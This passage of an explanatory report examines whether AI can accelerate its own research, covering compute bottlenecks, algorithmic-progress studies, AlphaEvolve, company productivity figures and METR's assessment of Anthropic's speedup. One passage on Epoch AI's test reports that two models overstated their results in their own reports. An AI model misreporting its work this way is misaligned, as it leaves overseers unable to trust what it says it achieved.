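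Researchers may also be able to learn what they need from much smaller runs, which Whitfill and Wu allow for in their model. If a run a thousandth of the full size gives a reliable answer, the laboratory can do 1,000 times as many experiments. But this raises the ceiling only once, so if σ is low, researchers could keep accelerating only by learning to get the same information from smaller and smaller runs.

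Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and further research could plausibly improve those predictions. But the gap between the small runs and the largest ones keeps growing, and a small experiment may reveal little about what works in the largest runs.

Better judgement is another way to use less compute. A better researcher might choose more informative experiments, notice errors in the code before starting a run, and stop runs that are going badly. If researchers currently learn nothing from nine out of ten experiments, perfect judgement would make the same chips ten times as productive, but there would then be no wasted runs left to avoid. Davidson includes this argument in his own account of the sceptical case, where progress is fast while researchers improve their use of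 compute and slows once they can improve it no further.

He adds that only one route has to succeed. If experiments on new architectures need too much compute, AI researchers could work on training data or the software around the model instead. A formula with a single σ does not account for this freedom to choose the kind of research that needs the fewest chips. But some alternatives would run out sooner than others, and a laboratory that had used them up would be left with the research that needs the most compute.

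Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. This fits his range for σ. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, the gap is much wider, with effort rising 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. He tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

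### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas don't look good at a small scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency that a well-known estimate attributes to better algorithms between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues first took a small transformer and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time. They measured how much extra compute each older version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but the improvements overlapped, so together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older kind of language model that transformers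 replaced. Even after adding generous estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small runs.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between them grew with the amount of training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. From these results, they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was in line with the trend for notable models in 2023 but well below that year's largest training runs. They estimated that the switch to transformers brought a 352-fold gain at that scale.

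The other large gain came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Later researchers found that this advice was wrong, partly because the experiments behind it were too small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the new balance is about as efficient as the old one at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. An automated researcher who relied on small runs could make the same kind of mistake.

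The remaining improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold. Transformers and the better balance account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same weight. A laboratory that never enlarged its training runs would have gained much less from the same discoveries.

These findings also weaken Davidson's argument from history. Progress may have continued despite the shortage of full-sized experiments because growing training runs kept increasing the benefit of earlier discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger modern transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of the same date, but they are always twice as efficient as a simpler transformer. An estimate of the returns to research that attributes that 63% to new ideas will be too high for a laboratory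 with a fixed supply of chips.

The evidence also has weaknesses. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from small runs. Researchers have worked less on scaling up LSTMs than transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. Its estimate for better data may also be too low. In Patel and Han's small training runs, described earlier, better data and methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that small runs can benefit a lot from recent work.

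### Better algorithms with no compute to use them

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how progress could stall. Researchers commonly assume that a model's capability C is the efficiency of its algorithms A multiplied by its training compute T. If T is fixed, C can then grow as far as A does. The appendix considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Here better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. If the laboratory then doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 400. Someone who assumed that C = A × T would divide capability by compute and wrongly conclude that the algorithms had become twice as good.

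If AI development worked like this, a million automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms and get almost no benefit from them until the laboratory bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues present the formula as an extreme case, and suggest a reason to be more optimistic about progress with a fixed supply of chips. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. They had little reason to look for methods useful only if compute stopped growing. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever current conditions make valuable.

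An AI told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that need less compute, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Magic's report that it matched a leading base model with about 50 times less compute suggests that such improvements are still possible. But one large gain doesn't show that similar gains would follow, and nobody knows how productive the search would be if a leading laboratory made it a priority.

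### Experiments that could measure σ

Most of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could test. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets, which would help estimate σ. Without random assignment, companies may give the most chips to their best researchers, which would make it hard to separate the effect of chips from that of talent. If researchers with a tenth of the compute make nearly as much progress, thinking can replace a lot of experiments.

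Ho and Whitfill propose scaling tests that could show how small a run can be before its results become misleading. They also suggest controlled comparisons of old and new training data, because existing estimates of how much progress comes from data rely on published papers, in which many things changed at once. They don't expect experiments to settle the whole debate, partly because researchers could still interpret the results with a flawed model.

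Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well as compute. This would be expensive with human teams, but a laboratory could use AI agents instead, and it could easily give one project 100 times as many agents as another. With compute fixed and equal weights, the formula predicts that 100 times the labour would raise research effort about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if it is 1 and only twofold if it is 0.5. Differences that large would be visible even in a rough experiment. The result would apply only to the agents used, because more capable ones might make better use of the same chips.

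A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. Their answers would show which input they think is scarcer but would reveal little about σ. Doubling the staff would raise output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could say which increase to expect.

Companies could also publish figures they already have. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring developers to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. If thinking gets cheaper, σ is probably above 1 if a developer responds by moving chips from experiments to AI researchers, and below 1 if it moves them the other way. Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking whether advances come mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few people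 repeatedly. These may be hard to tell apart, since the laboratories with the most compute can also hire the best researchers.

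## Measurements of the loop up to late 2026

### Chips and code that AI has improved

Google has used AI to help design its AI chips since 2020. Its AlphaChip system places blocks of circuitry on an empty chip one at a time and learns from a score for the finished layout, based largely on how much wire it needs. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), AlphaChip placed 25 blocks on Trillium, a chip Google announced that year, and used 6.2% less wire than the company's engineers did. That doesn't make the chip 6.2% faster. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that existing tools usually did better than AlphaChip. DeepMind replied that the researchers had skipped an important part of the training.

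AlphaChip gained very little from its own work. It only arranges circuits, so a faster chip just lets it finish the next layout sooner. The language models that Google later trained and ran on the new chips benefited most.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov and colleagues, describes a system that comes closer to a closed loop. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score each version. The best versions become the starting point for more changes.

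| What AlphaEvolve improved | Size of the gain | What benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to Google's computers | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity | Everything that runs there, soon after installation |
| A kernel for training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training 1% shorter | Later Gemini models |
| An arithmetic circuit in a future chip | Removes unnecessary parts | Models that run on later chips |

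If the 23% faster kernel in the second row saves only 1% of training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving is worth about three days of progress at that rate. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each pass through the loop takes months.

GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest 2026 case of a model helping to make itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) says the team used early versions to debug the model's own training and manage its release. The benefit reached the same model, but OpenAI gave no figure for the time saved. The gains that evaluators measured in 2026 were small or narrow. Claude Opus 4.8 made the NanoGPT speedrun about 1.5% faster, which improved the training of a tiny model but didn't improve Opus itself.

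### What the companies report

Gains in single programs don't measure how much AI contributes to research as a whole. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of coding agents for every workday of human labour. This figure counts running time, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the tokens the agents wrote. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown greatly over that period.

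A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on code for serving models.

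That failure rate matters because better serving code is one of the few improvements that can speed up a running model within days. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, saves a researcher's time but doesn't shorten the run.

According to the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each session had succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so success rates may rise because they learn what agents are good at, or fall because they start to delegate harder work. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

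In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may be biased. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since the easiest tasks to hand over may matter least.

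Some evidence suggests that Claude can also help with harder decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of choices made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found AI had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

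A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may refer to different periods or models. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview and didn't say how large the effect was.

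### A method the models had not seen

Most of the company figures cover tasks that a researcher has already defined. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested something closer to invention by giving two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asking them to find a better way to train AI. Epoch AI could compare their results directly with those of a method that human researchers had recently invented and neither model had seen.

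GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

This is only one problem, and many useful improvements need less originality. Still, the result fits the speedrun, where agents mostly adjusted existing settings. If AI speeds up routine work much more than invention, a laboratory could progress faster for a while and then run short of new ideas.

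### Signs that Anthropic has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers progress as well as the work behind it. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, staffing, compute and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

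The estimated speedup depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different analyses of the benchmarks put it between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI assistance alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

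In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, part of the apparent doubling was a one-time gain. Something similar may have happened earlier, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities sped up around then, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. A new method can therefore make progress faster for a time without AI doing the research.

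Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, defined as a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show the company has already met it.

### Why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster

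The sharpest break in any published trend comes from OpenAI. Cotra and Denain analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss, the average surprise per token, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the earlier rate means that each year's models gave the correct next token about 2% more probability, on average, than the previous year's. The later rate means about 17% more each year. At these rates, nine months of the new trend brought more improvement than the three years before it, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

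Part of the contrast may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the old trend look too flat by hiding some progress in 2024. OpenAI also tested the models on only a small amount of text. These problems affect the exact ratio more than the large fall in 2026, when the company didn't make that change.

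The timing also limits how much of the break AI agents could have caused. OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and the agents' total running time didn't overtake human working time until June, according to OpenAI. A model released in February or March had finished pretraining by then, and its methods were older still. Agents could have contributed more to later models, but they probably didn't start the acceleration.

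gw's explanation, that two years of mostly human research took effect at once, fits the start better. OpenAI also had spare compute that let it scale up further. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", and nobody has published data that would rule it out. Lorica notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing. That forecast would be odd if AI had already caused such a burst in early 2026.

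Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why two broad indices of capability stayed on trend while the loss did not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a much better base might gain less from long reasoning than its predecessors did, so its overall score would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

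Anthropic's experience suggests that a laboratory can make rapid progress without much larger training runs. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Some 2026 Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were the best available at release, and outsiders have typically overestimated Claude models' compute.

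This favours the proponents' argument, because an AI can help invent better algorithms but can't make more chips just by thinking. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even a fairly small training run can depend on a huge number of earlier experiments, and its methods may work well only at the scale where researchers developed them. We therefore can't infer from Kaplan's figures how fast Anthropic would progress if it stopped adding chips.

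### How strong the loop is

To sustain its own acceleration, AI has to do more than speed up research once. Cunningham and colleagues put the condition as a product of three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

Capability points here come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation holds compute fixed, so it leaves out the extra chips that better AI might pay for. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues includes that loop.

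The first quantity, the returns to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort to improve it had both been roughly tripling each year. The third comes from past models, whose scores rose by 6.5 points when their training compute was multiplied by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

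They had almost no direct evidence for the second quantity, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. Each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15% or so, since 1 × 0.154 × 6.5 is about 1. Gaining a point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and with returns of 1, that requires about 15% more research effort. If the last point gained supplies less than that, people or chips from outside the loop have to make up the difference.

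For a rough estimate of the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They compared this with February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. The gain per point is therefore the sixteenth root of four:

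4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9%.

This is well below 15%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because the engineers were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

### Why fourfold is probably too high

People can be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, using tools much weaker than today's, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and criticized its small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

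A gain in speed can also be larger than the gain in value. A researcher who makes ten graphs in the time one used to take may need only two of them. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median answer was that AI made people three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Another way to estimate productivity is from the amount of code engineers write. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If programming used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a productivity gain of 8^0.5, or 2.83-fold. METR (2026) found a gain of more than twofold in every model it tried, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, which would make the gain smaller.

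The table applies each estimate to the same 16 points. The loop strength is the product in the condition above, so an explosion is possible only if it exceeds 1. The last column shows how many times faster capabilities would eventually improve if outside inputs kept growing at their usual rate. For a loop of strength L, this is 1/(1 − L), because each gain produces a smaller one, and so on.

| Gain in productivity | Gain per point | Loop strength | Eventual pace |
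|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's engineers) | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 2.83-fold (from the amount of code) | 7% | 0.42 | 1.7 times |
| 2-fold (top of METR's survey range) | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 1.4-fold (bottom of METR's survey range) | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |

Even these values may be too high, because research effort also includes compute for experiments. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, quadrupling labour raises total effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

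### Whether later data change the verdict

A loop can double the pace without being strong enough to sustain an acceleration. As the last column shows, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace, which would then stay at its new level. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the verdict that the loop is too weak. Cotra points out in an essay that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but with a loop of strength 0.5 it would not compound.

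A stronger loop could also explain the doubling, because the table shows the eventual pace and Anthropic's pace may still be rising. The September estimate is an average over more than a year, while self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much the next point adds to productivity. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those added 19%, which is above the threshold. If productivity only doubled over those 8 points, each added 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing.

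The threshold could also be lower. They took a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a study of pretraining, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for all stages of training combined. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort tripled, returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI and others were spending far more on AI research labour by the middle of 2026. If effort was also growing tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

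In November, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examined each link in the loop. Davidson now thinks each gain in capability adds much more research labour than he previously believed, because Anthropic's labour grew quickly while its models advanced by only about two years' worth of normal progress. He found the evidence that extra labour leads to more total research less convincing. A doubling of the pace is evidence against the view that labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it fits a limit at several times the present pace just as well.

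He also thinks that a given amount of research brings somewhat more progress than he had assumed. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration would have to raise this estimate even more, unless hiring or the growth of compute for experiments also sped up, because something must have made progress faster. Davidson sees the new data as evidence for accelerating progress but thinks it "could still go either way."

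The later data seem to weaken the September verdict, but they don't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, and every figure comes from a period when companies were adding both chips and staff. The missing quantity also gets harder to estimate as models improve, because tests have to keep up with them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) already describes this problem in METR's own evaluations. A company could measure the quantity more directly by randomly assigning researchers either its newest model or the previous one, giving everyone the same compute, and comparing how much progress the two groups make.
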